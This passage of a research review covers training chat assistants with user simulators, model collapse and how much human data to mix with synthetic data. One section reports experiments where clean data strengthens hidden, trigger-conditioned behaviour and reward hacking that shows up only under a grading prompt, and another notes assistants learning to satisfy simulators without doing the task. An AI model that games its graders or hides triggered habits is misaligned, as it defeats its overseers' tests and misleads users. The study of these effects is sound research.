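| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

When tested with the fully role-played user, the assistant trained with that user was level with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. When tested with the second fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the role-played user was 9.8 points behind. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had the highest score in every row, so practice with difficult users apparently prepared it for easy ones too.

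The gap between this assistant and the one whose role-played partner had started from real messages also widened during conversations with the fine-tuned simulator. Both assistants' scores fell in later turns, but the second assistant's fell faster. With the role-played simulator, the gap stayed about the same.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. For a conversation of $H$ turns, they prove that

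$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

where $J_{\text{real}}$ and $J_{\text{sim}}$ are the total rewards that an assistant can expect with real and simulated users, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one turn, and $\delta_i$ measures how differently the two kinds of user behave at turn $i$. The factor $(H-i)$ is there because an early difference affects every turn after it. If $\delta_i$ is always 0.1, the gap can be at most 1.5 times $R_{\max}$ over five turns and 5.5 times over ten. This is only an upper limit. A simulator that never makes typing mistakes differs from people at every turn, but the difference may hardly affect how well the assistant does.

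Suh and colleagues scored their simulators on nine measures of realism and compared the scores with the quality of the resulting assistants. Simulators that were closer to people in meaning, in the spread of message lengths and in when they stopped tended to produce better assistants. Average word length and capitalisation showed no such relation. The comparison includes only a handful of simulators, so it is suggestive at best, but it implies that some stylistic gaps between simulators and people are harmless.

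The mismatch probably isn't the full explanation. Even when tested with the two fine-tuned simulators, the assistant trained with the fully role-played simulator scored 12 points higher than the untrained assistant, yet human participants liked the two assistants equally. The judge models that scored this test had also supplied the training rewards, so all the trained assistants had learned to give responses that those judges rate highly, and people may rate them differently. This can't explain why one trained assistant beat another, since both had the same judges, but it is a good reason to trust the human preferences over the scores.

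### Do larger simulators help?

A more capable model might simply be better at playing a user, so the researchers tried two newer models in the role-played simulator with personas and three sizes of the fine-tuned simulator.

| Simulator | Size in parameters | WildBench requirements met by the trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Role-played, Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 57.7% |
| Role-played, Qwen3 | 14 billion | 57.5% |
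| Role-played, Qwen3 | 32 billion | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 64.8% |

They conclude that greater size helps fine-tuned simulators but not role-played ones, though their figures show a less sharp contrast. Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 14 billion parameters brought no significant gain. Increasing it from 14 to 32 billion did, with the new assistant winning 56.8% of comparisons against the old one. The same increase with the Qwen3 role-players gave a win rate of 53.3%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, which is also above chance, but only just.

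The evidence is clearer that using a larger simulator didn't make up for the lack of human data. The assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with the 32-billion-parameter role-player in 57.4% of comparisons.

Even much stronger models simulate users who are unrealistically easy to help. In *MIMESIS*, a project at Meta, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash play the customers in τ-bench. The agent succeeded in 82% to 84% of tasks with these simulated customers, compared with 63.6% with people.

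### Results with other assistants

*MIMESIS* also comes closest to repeating the Berkeley experiment with a larger assistant. Its 9-billion-parameter simulator first learned from 21.2 million examples of people's messages in 62 collections of conversations. It then trained on 2,155 conversations in which users had recorded why they wrote each message and how they felt about the responses. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for realistic behaviour, including 13 kinds of awkward behaviour, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned.

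They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the user, then tested both in eight task environments with nine simulated users that neither copy had trained with. The copy trained with the new simulator scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.54 against the other copy's 26.10. The gain varied by environment. With one test user, it scored 19.2 in FunctionGym against the other copy's 6.4, but 11.7 in TravelGym against 14.5.

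This supports the Berkeley result in a model more than twice the size, but the nine test users were models, so the averages don't show what people would think of either agent. The simulator also had extra training, which makes it hard to say how much of its advantage came from human messages. Practice with GPT-5.5 still helped considerably here, since the untrained agent averaged only 16 to 20 with most of the test users. Role-played users may help more when a task has a definite goal than when someone is choosing between two drafts of a blog post.

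*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simulators trained on WildChat produced better assistants than prompted ones did. The paper's simulators both reply to each response and rate it, which removes the need for separate judge models and cuts training compute by more than half.

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to help with document editing and mathematics, first with a prompted simulator and then with one they had fine-tuned.

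| Simulator used in training | Editing: overlap with the target text | Mathematics: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Prompted | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted simulator made the assistant better at mathematics but worse at editing, the more open-ended task. This matches the Berkeley results, where role-played users did relatively badly on open-ended work. The researchers attribute the damage to simulators that accept poor edits or give away the answer, so that the assistant learns to satisfy the simulator without doing the job. Their fine-tuned simulator learned from conversations produced by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, not people, so a simulator can evidently be made better for training without new human data, at least on tasks with a known target.

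None of these assistants has more than 8 billion parameters. A frontier model may already handle vague or impatient users well, which would leave less to gain from training with realistic simulated users. It may also be better at finding and exploiting a simulator's quirks, which would make realism more important. Experiments on small models can't show which effect is larger.

### A model trained on people, or the logs themselves

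The winning simulator in the Berkeley study is a model that learned from users' messages. In every training conversation, a person had written the first message and the simulator wrote the user's later ones. The study shows that such a model can write the user's side of the training data better than a model that has only learned to be an assistant, but it doesn't show that people must write that side.

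That simulator was also far from perfect. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested the released version on 2,000 goals. A conversation counted as valid if the simulator conveyed at least 80% of what the user wanted, ended the conversation itself, avoided faults such as repeating itself, and wrote messages that at least one of three detectors classified as human-written. Only 14.1% of its conversations passed, the best result for any earlier simulator, compared with 46.2% for the paper's own model, UserLM-2.0. The test was probably harder than the simulator's original job, because many goals had several parts and there was no real first message to start from. Even so, a simulator can evidently be useful for training without following its goal closely, and a better one might bring larger gains.

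Developers with real logs can also train an assistant without a simulator. Suh and colleagues gave the assistant real WildChat conversations up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next response and rewarded it for that response alone. This assistant met 61.0% of WildBench's requirements, compared with 61.5% for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and it beat every assistant trained with a role-played user. Training on the logs has an advantage on WildBench because the test has exactly the same form as the training. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did better, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. The human participants never tried the assistant trained directly on the logs, so we don't know how much a simulator adds for real users.

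## Why would adding human data help, and how much is enough?

The Berkeley study suggests that human data still helps, but how much a developer needs is less clear. Theorists have studied what happens to models trained on too little human data, and other researchers have mixed human and model-written data in different proportions. Most of this work concerns pretraining or narrow tasks, so its ratios don't apply directly to chat assistants.

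### How rare kinds disappear

The best-known account of model collapse comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They studied chains of models, each trained on the previous model's output. Early in the chain, models lose information about the tails of the data, where the rare examples are. Later models produce output that has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

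Rare kinds of request disappear first because a random sample can miss them entirely. If one request in 10,000 concerns a particular tax form, a random sample of 10,000 requests will contain one on average, but has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained only on a sample without the request may never produce it again. A kind that makes up a tenth of the data is almost certain to appear in the sample. Shumailov and colleagues describe two other sources of error: models too inflexible to represent the data, and training procedures that fit it imperfectly. All three kinds of error can build up from round to round.

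Chance alone removes words slowly, though. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that, in a simple model of text, the number of training rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data. A word that appeared 1,000 times should last about 100 times as long as one that appeared ten times.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on a real language model by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation of every 64-token passage, and these continuations became the next model's training data. The ninth model in the chain continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly.

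This evidence is weaker than it looks for two reasons. The chain that kept some original text also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the human text may not account for all of the benefit. The models also generated their continuations with beam search, which looks for the most probable text instead of sampling from the whole range, and this presumably sped up the loss of variety.

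### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the main version of that experiment, each new dataset replaced the last. Developers rarely throw away data they have collected, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing old data with adding to it. The team pretrained a series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model generated a new set of stories as large as the original set.

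When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on held-out stories rose with every round. When the researchers kept everything and added the new stories, the loss stayed level or fell. Part of this could have come from having more data, so they also tried fully model-written sets that grew at the same pace. Those models still got worse, only more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so what the experiment shows is the value of keeping the original data, whoever wrote it.)

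A simple mathematical model gives the same pattern. Take a linear model with $d$ inputs, fitted to $T$ examples whose labels have noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If each round's data replaces the last, the error after $n$ rounds of fitting is

$$E = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

and so grows without limit. If the data accumulates instead, $n$ gives way to the sum $1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots$, which never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, replacing the data multiplies the first round's error by ten, while accumulating it multiplies that error by at most 1.55.

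These results measure average error, which can stay low even as rare kinds of examples disappear. When the same researchers ran the experiment on photographs of faces with accumulated data, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

### Why the theorists disagree

Theoretical results differ widely on how much synthetic data is harmless. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that even a small fraction does harm that persists as datasets grow very large. The intuition is that more data averages out random errors but not consistent ones, so if a fixed share of the examples is always wrong in the same direction, the model eventually stops improving. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates a maximum amount of synthetic data below which a mixture can avoid collapse.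 In the accumulation result, human data can shrink towards zero as a share of the total while the error stays bounded.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers count any rise in error compared with training on real data, while others require the error to grow without limit. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that collapse is avoidable.

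Schaeffer and colleagues weighed the studies by how realistic their conditions are. They expect that training on accumulated data won't cause a catastrophic decline but will cause models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how fast. This loss is the more relevant definition of model collapse for instruction data, because critics of model-written requests complain mainly about what those requests leave out.

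Their forecast is about pretraining, and none of the results above describes one ordinary round of instruction tuning. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned their models repeatedly, on articles instead of instruction and response pairs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained theirs, also repeatedly. A developer might train a student on Magpie only once, and the student has already been trained on a great deal of human text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links collapse in practice mostly to models trained on their own unfiltered, repetitive output, and says that human data, several generator models and strong filters largely avoid the problem.

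Still, instruction data may have been through more rounds of model generation than a developer realizes. Evol-Instruct rewrote Alpaca's instructions, which a model had written, and some of Magpie's instructions may be near-copies of data that other models helped to produce. Public datasets don't always record how many rounds there have been.

The theory closest to current practice comes from *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026). Its inputs are real, but a biased teacher supplies some of the labels, much as a model might answer requests written by people. The paper derives an exact condition under which training on the teacher's labels first and real labels second beats training on the real labels alone. Synthetic data can therefore help even when it is biased, at least in a linear model.

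### A toy example with a rare kind of request

Generators can also lose rare kinds of data much faster than they would by chance alone. Developers often sample text at a "temperature" below 1, which makes likely choices more common and unlikely ones rarer. At a temperature of 0.7, the chance of each choice becomes proportional to $p^{1/0.7}$, where $p$ is its original probability.

Suppose 1% of requests are of a rare kind and the generator picks kinds of request in this way. The rare kind gets a weight of $0.01^{1/0.7}$, or about 0.0014, and everything else gets $0.99^{1/0.7}$, or about 0.986, so the rare kind makes up about 0.14% of the generated requests. If the next generator learns from those requests and samples in the same way, the rare kind's share falls to about 0.0085%.

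Now suppose that in every round the developer makes 10% of the data human-written, choosing the requests at random. Those requests contain the rare kind at its true rate of 1%, so they contribute 0.1 percentage points each time. If $s$ is the rare kind's current share and $g(s)$ its share after sampling, the next share is

$$0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times g(s).$$

| Round | Rare kind, no human data | Rare kind, 10% random human data |
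|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.14% | 0.23% |
| 2 | 0.0085% | 0.115% |
| 3 | 0.00015% | 0.106% |
| Long run | Close to 0% | 0.105% |

Random mixing keeps the rare kind of request in the data, but at about a tenth of its true frequency. Nearly all of these rare requests come directly from the human data, because the generator produces almost none. Accumulating the data helps for longer but doesn't solve the problem. If the developer keeps everything and adds an equal amount of generated data each round, rare requests make up 0.57% of the data after one round and 0.40% after two. Their number never falls, but their share keeps falling as the human portion of the data shrinks.

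Choosing the human requests deliberately works much better than sampling them at random. To hold the rare kind at 1% of the mixture, about 8.7% of the human requests would have to be of that kind. In a set of 10,000 requests with 1,000 written by humans, that means 87 rare ones, where a random sample of the same size would have about ten. The developer has to know which kinds are rare and find examples of them, which is a separate problem.

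Real generators apply temperature to each token, not to kinds of request, so the actual loss could be smaller or larger. The direction matches Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with children's stories, in which error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. Unlike loss by chance, this narrowing is already large after one round, so it could matter for ordinary instruction tuning.

### A little human data in eight datasets

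Ashok and May (2024) ran the main experiment on mixing ratios in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, using eight existing datasets. In four, the trained model decides whether a passage supports a claim, and in the other four it answers a question about a passage. For each human-written example, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same passage and had it write a new claim and label, or a new question and answer. They then trained Llama-3-8B on sets of a fixed size, replacing more and more of the human examples with synthetic ones.

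On almost every dataset, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with model-generated ones did little harm, but replacing the last 10% did a lot. In further tests on sets that were almost entirely model-generated, each with 5,000 examples (500 for the smallest dataset), including just 125 human examples in 5,000 reliably improved on having none. The table shows the question-answering results, scored from 0 to 100 by how closely the wording matches a reference answer. The last two columns are averages of three runs.

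| Dataset | All human | 10% human | No human | 125 human in 5,000 | No human in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 | 38.4 | 19.1 |
| FairyTaleQA | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 | 69.5 | 59.6 |

The same pattern appeared with other student models, with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as generators, and in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian. The point where performance dropped varied by language. With sets of only 1,000 examples, results were less stable, and human data didn't always help.

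So few human examples may matter so much partly because they teach the student what an answer in that dataset looks like. The synthetic answers tended to be longer than the human ones, which lowers scores based on matching wording. On CoQA, removing the last human examples cut the share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 36.2% to 13.6%. But one of the looser measures, which checks only whether one text contains the other, stayed at 58.2%, so some of the students' answers were probably right but in the wrong form.

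That can't explain the drop in fact-checking, where the student only has to choose a label. Another experiment suggests that the human examples helped mainly because they came from the same dataset as the test. When Ashok and May trained students on two fact-checking datasets and tested them on a third, more human data still helped, but the gains were steady. Replacing all the human data with synthetic data lowered scores by 5.6 to 7.4 points, and the last quarter of the replacement accounted for only 0.5 to 2.9 of those points. A small human sample therefore seems most valuable when it comes from the same source as the requests the model will receive, which for an assistant means its own users.

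These tasks also differ greatly from open-ended chat because the passage is always supplied, the answers are short, and there is usually one correct answer. The experiment changes both who wrote the question and who wrote the answer, so it can't show which mattered. The human and synthetic categories also overlap. Every generation prompt included three human-written examples, and in one dataset, WANLI, GPT-3 drafted the "human" examples before people revised and labelled them. The results are good evidence that a small amount of relevant human data can be worth having, but they don't show that 2.5% or 10% is enough for a chat assistant.

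### What a human example is worth

How many synthetic examples would it take to match a few human ones? To estimate this, Ashok and May first trained students on synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted a curve to their scores:

$$y = a_0 + a_1 \log x$$

Here $x$ is the number of synthetic examples and $y$ the score. The logarithm means that every doubling of the data adds the same number of points. They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, measured the new score $y^*$, and solved for the size of a purely synthetic set that should reach it:

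$$x^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{y^* - a_0}{a_1}\right)$$

Say a student trained on 5,000 synthetic examples gains 3 points from 200 human ones, and that $a_1$ is 2. To gain those 3 points from synthetic data, the set would have to grow by a factor of $e^{3/2}$, or about 4.5. That means about 17,400 more synthetic examples. (These numbers are invented, but the result is close to the real one for WANLI.)

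On WANLI, it took an average of 17,671 extra synthetic examples to match 200 human ones, or about 88 per human example. Adding human examples is therefore the cheaper way to improve if each costs less than about 88 times as much as a synthetic one. The paper's sentence on price appears to be reversed, since it recommends human annotation when a *synthetic* example costs more than 73 times as much as a human one. The figure of 73 also doesn't match the average in the paper's results.

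| Dataset | Synthetic examples per human example (median) | Synthetic examples per human example (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| ROPES | 30 | 87 |
| WANLI | 85 | 88 |
| FairyTaleQA | 185 | 1,410 |

The answer depends on the task. On FEVER, scores soon stopped improving with any kind of data, so human examples could help little. On FairyTaleQA, scores changed so slowly as data was added that a small difference in score corresponded to an enormous number of examples. Ashok and May don't take those numbers literally. They suggest that human data may sometimes raise performance to a level that no amount of synthetic data would reach.

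At the 130-to-1 price ratio implied by Banerjee and colleagues' cost estimates for helpfulness data, human examples would be worth buying only for FairyTaleQA. The calculation covers only the first 200 human examples, and the next 200 would presumably be worth less. The experiment therefore supports buying a small human sample and measuring how much it helps more than it supports any particular exchange rate.

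### Mixtures in instruction tuning and pretraining

There is less evidence from instruction tuning itself. In *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023) started with about 40,000 Chinese examples that people had checked and sometimes revised. They then added synthetic examples, with instructions from the Alpaca collection and responses by GPT-4. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter student model on two sets of exam questions after ten passes over the data.

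| Training data | AGIEval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Human-curated only | 37.6 | 37.3 |
| Plus 2,560 synthetic examples | 39.2 | 37.7 |
| Plus about 41,000 synthetic examples | 34.4 | 36.2 |

Adding a small amount of human data helped slightly, but adding a large amount made the results worse. When each test prompt included five worked examples, the large amount again gave the worst results, while the small amount raised one score and lowered the other.

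The two sets differed in subject as well as source, so this result doesn't establish that too much synthetic data makes human data less effective. Much of the human-curated set came from school exams and logic tests, which resemble the benchmarks. Alpaca's instructions are mostly general requests, so adding 41,000 of them halved the share of exam-style data. A large set of ordinary human requests might have had the same effect.

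The order of training can matter as well as the amounts. Faysse, Viaud and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Instruction Fine-tuned Model Evaluation to Guide Industrial Applications*, added up to 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, to a synthetic instruction set. The student first learned the expected answer format, then got better at the task. Synthetic examples taught the format as well as human ones did, even with random labels, though human examples eventually gave better results. Training on 100 synthetic examples first and then on human ones was most efficient, because the student didn't use up scarce human data learning the format.

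This seems to conflict with the suggestion that human examples in CoQA taught the form of the answers. The results may differ because some synthetic examples imitated the required format more closely than others. A generator can copy a one-word sentiment label more easily than it can match the typical length of a human answer.

Small amounts of human data can even do harm, as in Banerjee and colleagues' summarisation test, where the human data included responses as well as instructions. None of these experiments shows how performance changes when only the share of human-written *instructions* varies and one model writes all the responses, which would be more useful to know for chat.

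Researchers have measured the effects of mixing ratios more carefully in pretraining, where a single round of training on synthetic text can already do harm. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on mixtures of human and synthetic text and measured their perplexity on new human text (lower is better). On Wikipedia, perplexity was 24.3 after training on human text alone, 30.7 with the mixture containing the most synthetic text, and 46.1 with no human text. As in the fact-checking and question-answering tasks, removing the last of the human data did the most damage. The researchers also found that the synthetic text covered only a small part of the range of the human text.

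They propose keeping human text and letting a model replace only the words it predicts with high confidence, and they prove that this limits the error. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the proof assumes the number of edits shrinks by a fixed proportion each round, but in a test with GPT-2 the number hardly fell.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found that a much higher share of synthetic text was useful. They had small models rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or maths problems, then pretrained new models on mixtures of the rewritten pages and ordinary web text. Every mixture from 10% to 90% synthetic beat the best web text alone, which averaged 13.8 across 12 benchmarks. The best mixtures were 60% to 80% synthetic and averaged 16.8.

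Two differences probably explain most of the contrast. First, perplexity on human text favours models trained on human text, while question-and-answer benchmarks favour the structured formats that Niklaus and colleagues generated. Second, each of their synthetic examples was based on a human-written page, so even the purely synthetic sets contained a lot of human information. Dropping the ordinary web text still lowered the average score for all four formats, from 14.3 to 12.3 for tutorials but only from 15.3 to 15.2 for maths problems. Scores fell mainly on tests of everyday language and common sense.

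Which human text was added often mattered more than whether any was added. When the tutorials came from low-quality web pages, mixing them with high-quality pages gave an average of 13.0, while mixing them with low-quality pages gave 9.6. A developer who tracks only the percentage of human data would miss that difference.

Average scores can also hide changes in rare knowledge. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) reports that models trained on mixtures of real and synthetic data improve in three phases as the data grows, with changes in how they learn common and rare knowledge. A ratio that looks harmless in a small trial could therefore have different effects at full scale. Developers would need to test several ratios on the kinds of request they care about, including rare ones.

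### When clean data makes bad data worse

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases where good data strengthens the faults in bad data, although the argument so far assumes that it dilutes them. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote 5,000 lists of numbers under instructions to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for one came from a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction. A new student trained on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

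Training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps had no effect, so longer training wasn't the cause. In sets with a fixed total of 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% came from the German-speaking model, and it disappeared at 100%.

The explanation is that the student needs a contrast. If every list comes with the name Michael, the student can link the hidden German habit to the task of listing numbers, and the habit won't show up elsewhere. The clean lists show that the task doesn't call for German, which leaves the name as the likely cause. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for how much of the habit the student shows when a question contains the name:

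$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of bad examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, $q$ measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones, and $a$ and $c$ are constants. With the illustrative constants $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 bad examples alone give a value of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

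A more worrying version used examples of reward hacking, where a model exploits the way it is graded instead of doing the task properly. Each example had a system prompt that made passing the grading script the model's only goal. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the training set was clean answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt, the rate under the grading prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate under the ordinary prompt hardly changed, so a safety test that used only that prompt would have missed the problem.

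The type of clean data made a large difference. The rate was 9.7% with Alpaca in place of the matching clean answers. It was 6.0% with school maths problems, slightly lower than with no clean data. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with Alpaca removed the effect.

This does not show that adding human data is dangerous. The clean examples in both experiments were a model's own answers, the researchers built the bad data on purpose, and the students were small. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which clean data weakened a hidden behaviour or made no difference. But hybrid datasets can easily have the structure that causes the problem. If a generator has an unwanted habit and all its examples share a recognisable template, the contrast with human examples of the same tasks that lack the template might teach the student to show the habit only when the template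 is present.

Developers therefore need to test the student trained on the final mixture, using prompts that resemble each source of data, because checking each source separately could miss the effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and other signs of where the data came from before mixing, but they haven't tested whether that works.

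## How are human and model-written data combined in practice?

Developers collect more relevant human data because even a little helps so much. But human data also has faults, and in most of the methods in use, people supply only part of each example.

### What makes human data hard to use

Cost is the simplest problem. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference example can cost 130 times as much as a model-made one. Cost also limits what researchers can learn. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) couldn't test which steps of their human-and-model procedure mattered, because each variation would have needed another large round of paid annotation.

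Privacy restricts who can label the data. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLTHF* that a company that fine-tunes models for business customers often can't see all of a customer's data. Only the customer's in-house experts can, so the company can't simply hire a crowd to do the labelling.

Chat logs cost less per request, but much of their content is unusable. In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gathered 1.92 million conversations from seven public datasets, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They dropped near-duplicates, incomplete or non-English conversations, and any that overlapped with benchmarks, which left 690,000. Removing toxic content shrinks the logs further, and the people whose chats were logged aren't typical users.

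Paid writers fall into habits of phrasing. Liu and colleagues worked on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In MultiNLI, an existing dataset of 393,000 examples, crowd workers read the first sentence and wrote the second. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence still chose the right label 49.6% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing, so the writers had evidently left clues in their wording. On a set of examples that GPT-3 drafted and people checked, the same kind of classifier was right 41.6% of the time.

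Paid writers may also use chatbots, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected in their pilot. If they do, the developer pays human prices for model-written text and may count it as human-written when calculating the proportions of a mixture.

### Real requests with new answers

The simplest hybrid pipeline keeps users' prompts and replaces the assistant's responses. Feuer and Hegde used this method to build RE-WILD, the mixture that beat Magpie in their tests. It contains 246,750 WildChat conversations with responses by Qwen2.5-72B, 99,800 exam-style questions from the training portion of MMLU, and 20,000 model-written algebra problems. Real users wrote the instructions for about two-thirds of the set.

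The algebra problems came from Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. RE-WILD has about 40% as many examples as Tülu 3's own instruction-tuning mixture, yet a Llama-3.1-8B student trained on RE-WILD did better on average across nine benchmarks.

Feuer and Hegde varied only the responses, so their result doesn't show how a similar set with model-written requests would have done. The comparison by Ma and colleagues, which held the responder constant, is better evidence on that point. RE-WILD adds evidence that the value of more real requests depends on which model answers them. Feuer and Hegde trained student models on 100,000, 250,000 and 500,000 WildChat conversations. With the original responses, mostly from GPT-3.5, the gains soon tapered off. With responses from three newer models, the gains continued up to the largest size.

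New responses take fairly little compute to generate. The full project took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, or roughly 200 per model. Replacing responses causes a problem in longer conversations, because users wrote their second and third messages in reply to the original ones. If someone typed "make the second one shorter" after seeing a list, and the new response is a single paragraph, the conversation no longer makes sense.

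### Real requests as templates

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, use real requests as moulds for a far larger number of new ones. They aimed to produce enough instruction and response pairs to replace ordinary text in pretraining. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect about 21.5 million queries from 20 sources, including chat logs, search queries and web forums, and remove harmful ones and any that overlap with common benchmarks.
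2. Replace the specific parts of each query with labelled blanks. One resulting template asks for free apps that convert a file from one format to another, with a blank for each format. This step yields about 18 million templates.
3. Match each web document to templates that it could both fill and answer.
4. Have a small model fill the blanks and compose a response, at least 80% of which must be text copied from the document.
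5. Have another model grade each pair from 1 to 5, and keep those with a 4 or 5.

For example, a model might use a page about audio software to turn the file template into a question about WAV and MP3. A user supplied the form of that question, and the page's author supplied most of the words in the answer.

Patel and colleagues pretrained models with 1.8 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens each, all derived from the same documents.

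| Pretraining data | MixEval | MixEval, hard version | Chat quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 24.0% | 17.1% | 3.5 |
| Model-written questions and answers | 27.1% | 18.9% | 3.4 |
| FineInstructions | 33.0% | 21.8% | 3.9 |

(MixEval draws its questions from several knowledge and reasoning tests.)

Part of the lead over the original documents must come from the format, because the test consists of questions and the model was trained only on questions and answers. The middle row is a fairer comparison, and FineInstructions clearly beat it. But FineInstructions also differs from that method in copying its answers from the documents, filtering them with a judge and writing questions that make sense on their own, while many of the rival questions can't be understood without the document. Nobody replaced the 18 million real templates with model-written ones and kept the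 rest the same, so the experiment can't show how much the real requests contributed.

The method also loses many of the requests it starts with. The researchers generated about 1.08 billion instructions from the larger collection of documents, but these used only 4.3 million different templates, about a quarter of the total. By their fitted curve, ten times as many documents would bring only about 1.7 times as many templates into use. They report that complex templates are hard to match and fill.

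The matching step drops any request that no document answers. A student's "Timetable?" would be dropped for the same reason it was missing from the faculty chatbot's generated questions. The remaining templates also lean towards search. About half of the instructions came from templates based on GooAQ, a collection of search queries, with 27% from Reddit questions, 9% from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6% from WildChat.

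### Real documents and imagined users

Templates keep the wording of real requests, whereas Zhu, Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce the circumstances that lead someone to make a request. They reasoned that a request comes from a person with some background knowledge and a motive, so a generator should have all three before it writes one.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct first scored 690,000 cleaned human instructions on seven criteria, such as specificity, complexity and real-world use. The 29,000 that met all seven became the seed set. Each seed was paired with a related web page, and the model described who might have asked the question and why. Guided by these examples, a model then generated a user and a motive from each new web page and wrote what that user would ask.

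The final SynthQuestions dataset has a million instructions that a model wrote from source pages. One page describes a genetic test for thyroid samples. The model generated a fictional medical researcher developing a diagnostic tool, then wrote a question of nearly 50 words about how to design one, including the weaknesses of current tests.

A Llama-3-8B student trained on the dataset scored 18.87% on AlpacaEval 2, against 14.62% for one trained on WildChat, although the two sets also had different responders. In a more informative ablation, the researchers generated 100,000 instructions using only real instructions as examples, without documents or imagined users.

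| Training set of 100,000 | AlpacaEval 2 | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, imagined users and real examples | 15.63 | 58.30 |
| Real examples only, chosen by similarity | 10.85 | 45.26 |
| Real examples only, chosen at random | 10.64 | 43.77 |

Showing a generator real requests alone therefore achieved much less than also giving it documents to ask about. Much of the improvement in maths came from the choice of documents, since leaving out those about maths and code lowered the maths score to 50.34. This test isolates the effect of the documents, most of which were presumably written by people, but not the effect of the real requests, because every version used them.

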